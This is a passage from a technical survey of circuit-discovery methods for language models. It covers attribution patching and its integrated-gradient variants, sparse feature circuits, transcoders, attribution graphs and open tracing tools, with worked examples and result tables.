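score of u → v = (z′ − z) · (average over N blended inputs of the gradient at the input of v)

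Each blended run is used to estimate effects for all the edges, so N runs take N times as much compute as the basic method. Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were enough on the tasks they checked and used five to be safe. KL divergence becomes usable again, because its gradient isn't zero on the blended inputs.

Blending the input takes little compute because all the activations move together, but this also means it measures something slightly different from patching. If U and V in the small network both shrink to zero at the same rate, V inhibits D less as U shrinks, so D stays on for three-quarters of the path instead of half. U's average gradient rises to 2.25 and its score to 4.5.

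| Feature | Ablation | Gradient × activation | Average gradient, feature moves alone | Average gradient, U and V move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| V | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The scores in the last column add up to 3.5, the change in y when both features go to zero. Integrated gradients guarantees this equality for the variables that define the path, but it doesn't guarantee that each score equals the effect of removing one feature alone.

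Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small and found its circuits at least as faithful as the basic method's when both used the same task metric. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 for completing a range of years and at least 0.2 for naming the country that a capital belongs to. On subject-verb agreement, the basic method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and the rest of the circuit can't work without that edge. On the Mary-and-John sentences, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

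It is less clear why EAP-IG does better. Its scores correlated with real patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, always higher than the basic method's. But its total error was not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges matched the ranking from patching less well. It matched better only among the top 50 or so edges. Since a small circuit consists of just those edges, that may be the whole explanation. A much simpler variant, which averages only the gradients on the clean and counterfactual prompts, came close to EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

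The experiments also undermine the earlier test of matching hand-made circuits. When the basic method's circuit was just large enough to include 90 per cent of the nodes in the hand-made Mary-and-John circuit, its faithfulness was zero.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Averaging along a path is a general remedy. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, instead looked for specific cases where attribution patching misses important nodes, and found two.

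The first is attention, where a head multiplies a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, small changes in its key hardly affect it, so the gradient is tiny. If only one key varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose the key's score, measured relative to the competing positions, is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the counterfactual one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The gradient on the clean prompt is 0.0025, which predicts a drop of only 0.02 when the score changes by 8.

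Their remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it:

score of a query or key = (new attention weights − clean attention weights) · (gradient of m at the attention weights)

The extra computation for all queries and keys combined is less than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this computation removed many of the most serious misses on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in.

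The second weakness concerns nodes like V, whose direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. If a node has a direct effect of +2 and a mediated effect of −2.2, its total effect is −0.2. If the gradient estimate of the mediated effect is −2.01, an error of less than 9 per cent, the node's score is −0.01, a twentieth of the true value. To guard against this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which breaks up the cancellation in at least some of the passes. They then average the absolute values of the scores, so the result measures how much a node might matter and has no sign.

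This correction, GradDrop, needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many with careful reuse of intermediate results. It fixed the three worst misses among MLP neurons on the Barcelona prompt. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different mediated routes. GradDrop helped less when scores were averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tended to occur only on particular pairs.

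Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP\*. They use it only to decide the order in which to patch nodes, so overestimates do no harm beyond wasting runs. To check whether they missed important nodes, they patch random subsets of the remaining ones and calculate an upper limit on the effect any single node could have. The method was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts.

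Other papers change the approximation itself. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, and *RelP* (2025) replaces the raw gradient with other rules for passing credit backwards.

### Steering the path away from flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that EAP-IG still takes too many of its steps where the gradient is close to zero, which they call saturation. For an edge in the Mary-and-John task, they found saturation in the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method builds the path step by step. From the current point, it moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the output on the counterfactual prompt, and it repeats this five times. As before, the score is the average gradient at the points visited times the change in the sender's output.

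With 2.5 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges, the circuits compare as follows:

| Method | Mary-and-John faithfulness | Time | Year-range faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on the Mary-and-John task is large, but the method takes nearly five times as much computation as EAP-IG. The year task left little room for improvement. More steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to unstable gradients near the end of the path.

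The reasoning behind the method is weaker than its results. A flat stretch does not in itself cause error. In the small network, the flat half of U's path brings the estimate down from 6 to the correct 3, and a path that avoided it would overestimate U again. Multiplying an average gradient by the straight-line change also loses the guarantee of integrated gradients once the path bends. Zhang and colleagues measured how faithful the circuits were and how much they overlapped with hand-made ones, but not how closely individual scores matched patching effects, so EAP-GP may choose edges better without estimating each edge's effect more accurately.

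### Keeping token positions apart

Most of these methods sum an edge's scores over all token positions, then keep or drop the edge at every position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two ways this can go wrong. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0. An edge with small scores at many positions can also outrank one that is decisive at a single position. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, removing the cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent, while using different samples of prompts changed only 3.9 per cent. The second problem had about as large an effect as the first.

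Their version scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions inside an attention head. The basic formula can't handle these edges because the sender's output isn't simply a term in the receiver's input. To score such an edge, they replace one query, key or value (the vector that the head copies from a position), recompute the head's output exactly, and multiply the change in that output by the gradient there. Like the attention correction of Kramár and colleagues, this keeps the softmax out of the linear approximation.

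Individual positions are easy to compare across prompts when all prompts follow one template. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They sum scores within each span and average them over prompts. A language model can create and apply the labels. When it was also given information about which tokens most affected the studied model's output, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human labels.

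The position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. On the year task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. However, the method requires scoring a far larger graph and labelling the prompts, and it can't combine prompts whose spans come in different orders.

### Circuits made of dictionary features

Most of this work treats heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, and knowing that one head affects another is little help in identifying what information passes between them. Marks and colleagues applied the same approximations to SAE features and called the results *sparse feature circuits*.

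The method first replaces the vector x with its decomposition wherever there is an SAE, whether for an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. The decomposition is the sum of the active features plus the constant and the error term. The total is still exactly x, so the model's output doesn't change. But the feature activations are now variables in the computation, so the backward pass can compute a gradient for each one. By the chain rule, a feature's gradient is the dot product of the gradient at x and the feature's direction v.

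The error terms are also nodes, although each is a whole vector with no interpretation. The dictionaries captured between 85 and 96 per cent of the variance in Pythia-70M's residual stream, depending on the layer, so leaving out the error terms would have meant studying a different and worse model.

The error is x minus the reconstruction, so raising a feature's activation raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount, and the feature's gradient would be zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when they compute feature gradients in the backward pass. That would distort the gradients of everything further upstream, so they pass the gradient at x straight back to earlier layers as if the dictionary were not there.

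Each node gets a score from attribution patching or integrated gradients, averaged over the prompts. Nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold stay in the circuit. Marks and colleagues compared both scores with real patching on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their main experiments, with ten steps between each node's own clean and counterfactual values.

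Their version interpolates activations inside the model instead of the input, so it has to process successive layers separately, and the computation it needs grows with both the model's depth and the number of steps. When Hanna and colleagues adapted it to heads and MLPs, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, which is faster.

### Isolating one edge between two features

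An edge score should cover only the influence that passes straight from an upstream node u to a downstream node d. Let M be the set of nodes in between. Marks and colleagues define the edge's weight through an intervention. Give u its counterfactual value, hold every node in M at its clean value, and see what value d takes. Then put that value of d into an otherwise clean run and record the change in the metric. The linear estimate has three factors:

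weight of u → d = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u with all nodes in M held constant) × (u_patch − u_clean)

The first factor is how much the metric changes with d, the second is how much d changes with u, and the third is how much u changes. The chain rule would also add a term for each node w between u and d, equal to the effect of u on w times the effect of w on d. Holding M constant removes these indirect paths from u to d. In software, a *stop-gradient* at w does this by treating w as a fixed number during the backward pass, so its term disappears.

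In the small network, D is the only node between V and the output. The full gradient of y with respect to V is 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5. A stop-gradient at D removes the second term and leaves 0.5 for the edge from V to the output, which is V's direct effect. No node lies between V and D, and the weight of that edge is 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2, which is V's mediated effect.

This restriction applies only to the middle factor. The first factor, ∂m/∂d, still includes all routes from d to the output. An edge's weight is therefore measured in units of the metric, and an upstream feature that strongly activates d has a weak edge to d if the metric doesn't depend on d.

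If d is an error term, it has hundreds of entries or more, and computing how u affects them individually would take one backward pass per entry. Marks and colleagues avoid this by first computing ∂m/∂d, treating it as a fixed list of numbers, and taking its dot product with d. The result is a single number, so one more backward pass gives its gradient with respect to u.

The edge formula uses gradients only at the clean values, even where the node scores use integrated gradients, so it still has the zero-gradient problem. If d is inactive on the clean prompt but the counterfactual value of u would activate it, ∂d/∂u is zero and the edge gets no weight.

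### Subject-verb agreement in two models

Marks and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In the others, the verb is inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars").

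Feature circuits needed far fewer nodes than neuron circuits to explain half of the behaviour, though Arora and colleagues overturned this result in 2026. The comparison was also uneven, because each error node in a feature circuit contains a whole vector, while a neuron is one number. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance collapsed, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs hurt it less. Much of what the circuits explained therefore depended on nodes that nobody could interpret.

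The features were easier to interpret than neurons. Human raters, most of them machine learning researchers, gave features from Pythia's agreement circuit an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, compared with 53 for random features and 30 for neurons from the corresponding neuron circuit. The feature circuits also contained nearly everything the models needed for the task. Ablating a few of their nodes destroyed performance, while getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

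Marks and colleagues examined smaller circuits by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, to understand how the models handle a relative clause. Both circuits have a route that carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, and a shorter one that immediately promotes matching verb forms at any point in the sentence. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and indicate whether its main noun is plural. In each model, the circuit for prepositional phrases shares more than 85 per cent of its features with this one, so the models seem to process the two constructions similarly. These circuits describe real parts of the mechanism, but their faithfulness is only 0.21, so they leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

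Marks and colleagues also ran the method on thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm found in ordinary text. One cluster consisted of sequences that count upwards, such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3". In its circuit, some features detect that a number followed the same word earlier and copy that number forward. Other features turn a number into its successor, and together the two groups produce the prediction "4".

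### Removing features from a classifier

One practical way to test the scores is to use them to change a model's behaviour in an intended way. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a balanced set of biographies, the Pythia classifier identified the correct profession in 62 per cent of cases, but its answers matched the person's gender in 87 per cent.

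They then computed a circuit for the classifier and read through all 67 features in it. They judged 55 to be unrelated to the profession, mostly because these features responded to gendered words and names, and set those 55 to zero. Accuracy on the profession rose to 88 per cent, and the match with gender fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. Retraining the final layer on the original biased data raised accuracy to 93 per cent, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma, removing 43 of 46 features had a similar effect on the match with gender but raised accuracy only from 68 to 76 per cent. Retraining then raised it to 95 per cent. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing in either model.

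## Attribution graphs: making the contribution of one feature to another exact

Gradient estimates can be inaccurate where a model's output is a nonlinear function of its activations. Since 2024, several groups have tried to remove this nonlinearity from the calculation instead of approximating it more closely. They replace each MLP layer with a transcoder and freeze the model's other nonlinear parts at their values on the prompt. The direct contribution of one feature to another is then a product of known numbers.

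### Why an edge through an MLP is only an estimate

When an SAE feature A is active before an MLP layer and a feature B is active after it, B usually depends on a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The standard score for the edge from A to B is A's activation times the derivative of B with respect to A. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this derivative is taken through the MLP, so it changes with the input even if A's activation stays the same.

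An invented example with two neurons shows the problem. B is the sum of the neurons' outputs, ReLU(A − 1) and ReLU(A + C − 3), where A and C are upstream features.

| Input | B | B without A | True effect of A | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2, C = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A = 2, C = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

A's score is wrong in both rows. It also doubles from one row to the other, although A's activation stays the same, because C has switched on the second neuron.

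Patching would give the true effects, but only for one input at a time. Suppose a patch shows that a feature for Polish surnames is needed to activate a later feature. As Dunefsky and colleagues note, we still wouldn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active when the later feature is not.

### Following features through attention

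Attention layers are easier to handle, because they become linear once the attention pattern is frozen. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector. A feature's *pre-activation* is the number its encoder computes before the ReLU. Here it is a dot product with the long vector, so it splits into one term per head:

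pre-activation = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + wₙ·zₙ

The z's are the heads' outputs and the w's are the matching pieces of the feature's encoder vector. Each head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, so we can also split the same number by the position the information came from. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution, by analogy with direct logit attribution. One of their features predicts "board" after the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black", and the split shows how much each earlier token contributed to activating it.

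*Recursive direct feature attribution* repeats the step. The residual stream at each earlier position is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, including the SAE features of earlier attention layers, so each of those features makes an exact contribution once normalisation is frozen as well. One can then decompose the strongest contributor in the same way, moving back towards the input. The recursion stops at MLP layers, because their nonlinearity can't be decomposed like this. The tool that Kissane and colleagues released for GPT-2 small follows features only from one attention layer to another.

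### Splitting an edge into an activation and a fixed weight

Transcoders remove this barrier. The only nonlinear step in a transcoder is the one that sets each feature's activation. Between one feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector there is just the residual stream, where everything is added together. For two transcoder features i and i′ at the same token position, with i in the earlier layer, Dunefsky and colleagues obtain:

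contribution of i to i′ = (activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of i′)

The activation varies with the input, but the dot product depends only on the learned vectors, so it is the same for every prompt. The example with A and B has no such fixed number.

When the features are at different positions, an attention head has to carry the information across. To compute an earlier position's contribution through one head, the method maps the later feature's encoder vector back through the head, takes its dot product with the residual vector at the earlier position, and multiplies the result by the attention weight. That residual vector is again a sum of earlier outputs, including those of transcoder features. The method starts at a chosen feature, finds its largest contributors, and repeats the search from each of them. It then merges the resulting paths into a circuit.

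Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by working out what a GPT-2 small feature responded to without looking at any text that activated it. They could see only how strongly features were active and how they were connected. On one token where the feature was active, features for semicolons at the same token contributed strongly to its activation, and features for a year, a surname and an opening bracket contributed from earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations. The examples that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

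They also returned to the task of completing a range of years, for which the eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 MLP layers is important. When they kept only a few units in that layer and set the rest to zero, transcoder features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. This was true until they added the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally and caused a sharp drop in performance. Even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original layer. These are a few case studies in a small model, and Dunefsky and colleagues say that a more systematic analysis would strengthen the results.

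### Linear computation graphs

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, combined the two approaches. They used SAEs for the token embeddings and attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLP layers. Everything that enters the residual stream is then a sum of features, an error term and the position embedding. For fixed attention patterns, the activation of any feature u is

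activation of u = ReLU(sum over its direct predecessors v of k × activation of v)

where k is the fixed strength of the edge from v to u. Only single steps are linear. Over two or more steps, the ReLU in a middle node may switch that node off, so the effect of changing an early feature isn't proportional to the change.

One example is a GPT-2 small feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 104 per cent of its activation at "1", 103 per cent at "2" and 314 per cent at "3". A contribution can exceed 100 per cent when other contributions are negative. Here, a closing-bracket feature suppresses the in-bracket feature, and one bracket has already closed by "3". On average, about 84 per cent of the opening-bracket feature's contribution passed through a single attention head.

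If one traces an output back through the whole graph, the attributions of the starting nodes (embeddings, positions and errors) sum exactly to the output's activation. Ge and colleagues use this to measure, without ablating anything, how much of an output a pruned circuit accounts for. This avoids the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed, where later layers compensate for a damaged one. But the score only adds up attributions, so it can't show how the model would behave if everything outside the circuit were removed.

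*Hierarchical Attribution* is a method for pruning circuits. The usual procedure scores every node in a backward pass and then deletes the low-scoring ones, so a node's score may include effects that run through deleted nodes. Hierarchical Attribution instead stops the gradient at a low-scoring node as soon as the backward pass reaches it. On 20 Mary-and-John prompts, the resulting circuits consistently recovered more of the logit than standard circuits of the same size.

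### Features that write to several layers

The *cross-layer transcoder* of Ameisen and colleagues changes what a feature can do. An ordinary transcoder feature adds to the output of a single MLP layer. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With x^ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ:

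feature activations at layer ℓ: a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ^ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

JumpReLU returns its input if the input is above a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error over all layers and a penalty on active features.

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to shorten the graphs. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information fades relative to the rest unless later layers keep amplifying it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, and someone tracing a path through it is less likely to lose it because of one missing link.

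The shortcut may leave out real computation. In the same example, the graph from ordinary transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it is wrong if the model really works this way.

Cross-layer transcoders also have many more parameters than ordinary transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, they estimate about 3,844 hours. They found that with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders do at least as well as ordinary ones, because they need fewer features in total.

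### How closely the dictionaries fit

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million. On average, 88 features were active per token in the small model and 235 in Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

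A stricter test is to run the model with the transcoder in place of all its MLP layers, which Ameisen and colleagues call the *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder made the same top prediction as the original in 50 per cent of cases. This is partly because errors build up, as each layer's input is made from the imperfect reconstructions before it. The test also left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a graph of the replacement model alone would often explain a prediction the original model didn't make.

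### The local replacement model and its error nodes

To deal with this mismatch, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. It differs from the replacement model in two ways:

- At every layer and token position, it adds an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.
- It keeps the attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation fixed at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

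All activations and logits now match the original model's exactly, but only on this prompt. The error terms are constants copied from one run, so they stay the same if someone changes a feature. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

The *attribution graph* describes this local model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the most likely output logits. Embeddings and errors have only outgoing edges, and logits have only incoming ones.

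An *error node* therefore affects later features but has no causes in the graph, so we can't trace back through it. This was possible in the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, where errors could also receive edges from earlier features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the method fails because of this limit, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens are errors, so the graph can't show what activated the refusal features.

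### The edge formula

Let s be a source feature in layer ℓ_s and t a target feature in a later layer ℓ_t. The weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a_s × sum over layers ℓ, with ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t, of [d_s^ℓ]ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

The activation a_s measures how strongly the source is present on this prompt. The decoder vector d_s^ℓ is what the source adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ for each unit of activation. The sum includes every layer where the source writes output that can reach the target. An ordinary transcoder feature writes to only one layer, so its sum has a single term.

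The encoder vector e_t picks out the part of the residual stream that activates the target. If the target is a logit, the equivalent vector is the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector of all tokens. Subtracting the average removes effects that raise all logits equally, which don't change the probabilities.

J^ℓ is a *Jacobian*, a matrix of derivatives. It describes how a vector added at the source's position and layer ℓ arrives at the target's position and layer. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which makes it a sum over the remaining routes. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's linear map and the attention weight. The sum excludes routes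 through later MLPs because they pass through other features and are counted in those features' edges.

Suppose a source feature on the token "Jordan" has an activation of 4 and writes to layers 1 and 2. One head in a later layer attends from the last token to "Jordan" with a weight of 0.6. The head's linear map transforms the source's two decoder vectors, and the results have dot products of 0.5 and 0.25 with the encoder vector of a target feature on the last token. If we ignore normalisation, the edge weight is 4 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 1.8.

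With frozen attention, the graph shows what the head carried from "Jordan" but not why it attended there. This is a serious gap, because some behaviours depend mainly on where the model attends.

### Incoming edges add up to the pre-activation

Since nothing nonlinear remains between the nodes, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the encoder has one. In the three-feature network, the edge from U to D is 2 × 1.5 = 3, the edge from V to D is −1, and the constant is −0.5, so D's pre-activation is 1.5.

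Edge attribution patching gave the edge from U to D a score of 6, measured in units of the output. In an attribution graph, the same edge has a weight of 3, measured in units of D. This weight doesn't depend on D's downstream effects, so an edge with a large weight may lead to a feature that hardly affects the output. Finding out how much the feature affects the output requires combining the edges along whole paths.

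The effect of removing a source can also differ from its exact contribution, because D can't fall below zero. With a JumpReLU, a small change can have a large effect. If D has a threshold of 1, lowering U from 2 to 1.6 reduces the sum from 1.5 to 0.9, below the threshold, and D drops from 1.5 to 0. The graph lists the contributions to the sum on this prompt, so predicting the effect of an intervention from them requires checking whether any feature crosses its threshold.

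The additive rule also limits what a feature can compute in one step. Ameisen and colleagues consider a feature that reads two numbers and is meant to be active whenever they add up to 5. Write f(a, b) for its pre-activation when the first number is a and the second is b. Because each number contributes separately,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature will be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. Detecting a sum therefore takes an intermediate layer of features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, some features respond to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and these activate features for sums ending in 5.

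### Computing the graph

The formula would be slow to apply to each pair of features separately. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes how to compute all the edges into one target together:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, errors, attention patterns and normalisation denominators.
2. Choose a target and place its encoder vector, or its unembedding vector, at the point where it reads the residual stream.
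3. Run a backward pass from there, treating the recorded quantities as constants.
4. For each earlier node, take the dot product of the gradient at its output with the vector it adds there. For a feature, this vector is the activation times the decoder vector.
5. Repeat for the next target.

This takes one backward pass per target, so the compute grows with the number of active features, not the number of pairs. Edge attribution patching takes less compute because it scores every edge from a single backward pass, but its scores are only approximate. In the planning study, each graph's output nodes were the smallest set of tokens that covered 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten tokens. The study limited each graph to the 7,500 feature nodes that seemed to matter most for those outputs. Computing a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and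 a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Researchers estimate each node's influence on the output to prune the graph, then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". The diagrams in papers usually show these groups, whose labels and boundaries depend on human judgement.

### "Michael Jordan plays the sport of"

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65 per cent confidence. Ameisen and colleagues found these main connections in its graph:

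| Connection | Features in between | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "plays" and "sport" to the logits | sport features, "say a sport" features | Raises basketball, football and other sports |
| "Michael Jordan" features to the logits | Basketball features | Raises basketball, lowers football |
| "Michael Jordan" features to the basketball logit | None | Raises basketball |
| "sport/game of" features to the basketball logit | None | Raises basketball |

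The first route raises the logits for sports in general, without favouring basketball. The second depends on who the person is. Both raise the basketball logit, so ranking contributions to that logit wouldn't separate them. Attributing to the difference between the basketball and football logits would mostly cancel the first route's contribution and leave the second's.

The "Michael Jordan" features affect the answer indirectly, by activating basketball features that change the logits, and directly, through edges to the basketball logit. As in the acronym example, attention heads carry the direct contributions to the end of the prompt. An attribution method that counted only edges into the logit would miss the indirect contribution.

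Interventions broadly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the sport group or the Michael Jordan group, the basketball logit fell sharply while the other group changed much less, as expected if the two groups act through separate routes. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect. The labels are approximate, since the Michael Jordan group includes features for other celebrities and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

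In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) traced the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Gemma-2-2B. They found basketball features, as in the English case, and a separate set of features for Spanish text. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal values, the model continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The continuation was still about basketball, which suggests the model represents the sport and the language separately.

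### Open tools in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers outside Anthropic build attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, a free library. According to Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announcement, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research connected it to the website Neuronpedia. The library computes a graph from a single prompt, displays it for labelling, and lets users change features to test their interpretation. Earlier open tools had worked with models of up to 2 billion parameters, and the 2025 version reached 14 billion. It can run Gemma-2-2B on a free Google Colab machine, and Neuronpedia requires no programming.

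The library can only trace models for which someone has trained transcoders. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page and Decode Research's *Releases* list the following by spring 2026:

| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | Ordinary and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | Ordinary and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Ordinary |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 8 billion | Ordinary |
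| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Ordinary and cross-layer |

Since February 2026, users have been able to trace back from any token or any direction in the residual stream, including the difference between two logits. Decode Research also fixed a bug in January that had made error nodes and their edges too large in some Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 graphs. The bug affected transcoders with a linear shortcut from input to output, because the code omitted the shortcut when computing the error. Graphs made with these transcoders before the fix understate how well the transcoders explain the models.

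Training a cross-layer transcoder is still the most computationally demanding step. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that divides features among several chips and compresses stored activations. For Llama-3.2-1B, they trained 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total, on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, and compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. Circuit-tracer can load the trained transcoder directly. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8, which means roughly that features, rather than error nodes, carry four-fifths of the influence traced from input to output. Training directly for this score instead of for low reconstruction error gave unstable results.

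Researchers have started to use the same construction outside pure language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the edge formula to a version of Gemma-3 that takes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds local replacement models for image generators. Attribution in these generators shifts from the text part of the network to the image part during generation, though the shift was weaker in one of the three models tested.

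## Tracing through the model's own neurons and weights

The edges of an attribution graph are exact, but they connect features from a trained dictionary that only partly reproduces the model. Some researchers therefore trace circuits through units the model already has. Arora and colleagues use the neurons of the MLP layers, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides up the weight matrices.

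Their main complaint about dictionaries is reconstruction error, which enters the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. Another is that a dictionary fits one set of weights, so following a circuit through a model's training takes extra work at every stage. A third is *feature splitting*, in which one property is spread over several narrower features. If a feature for plural nouns split into features for plural animals, plural tools and so on, each would get part of the attribution, and all might fall below the cut-off. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a dictionary computes a different kind of function from the layer it imitates, so it gives little guidance on which weights to edit to change a behaviour.

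### Neurons in a gated MLP

Many current models, including Llama 3.1, use a *gated* MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. With x for the normalised residual vector:

gate value g = w_gate · x, up value u = w_up · x

activation h = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g)

The factor σ(g) lies between 0 and 1, close to 1 when g is large and positive and close to 0 when g is large and negative. The layer then multiplies all its activations by a matrix, the *down-projection*, so each neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Activations can be negative, and Arora and colleagues use separate descriptions for a neuron's positive and negative sides.

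Ordinary gradients can give scores with the wrong sign here. At g = −2, SiLU returns −0.24, and its slope is −0.09 because the curve rises again to the left of its minimum. Multiplying the slope by g gives a score of +0.18, but the true effect of g, compared with setting it to zero, is −0.24.

### RelP

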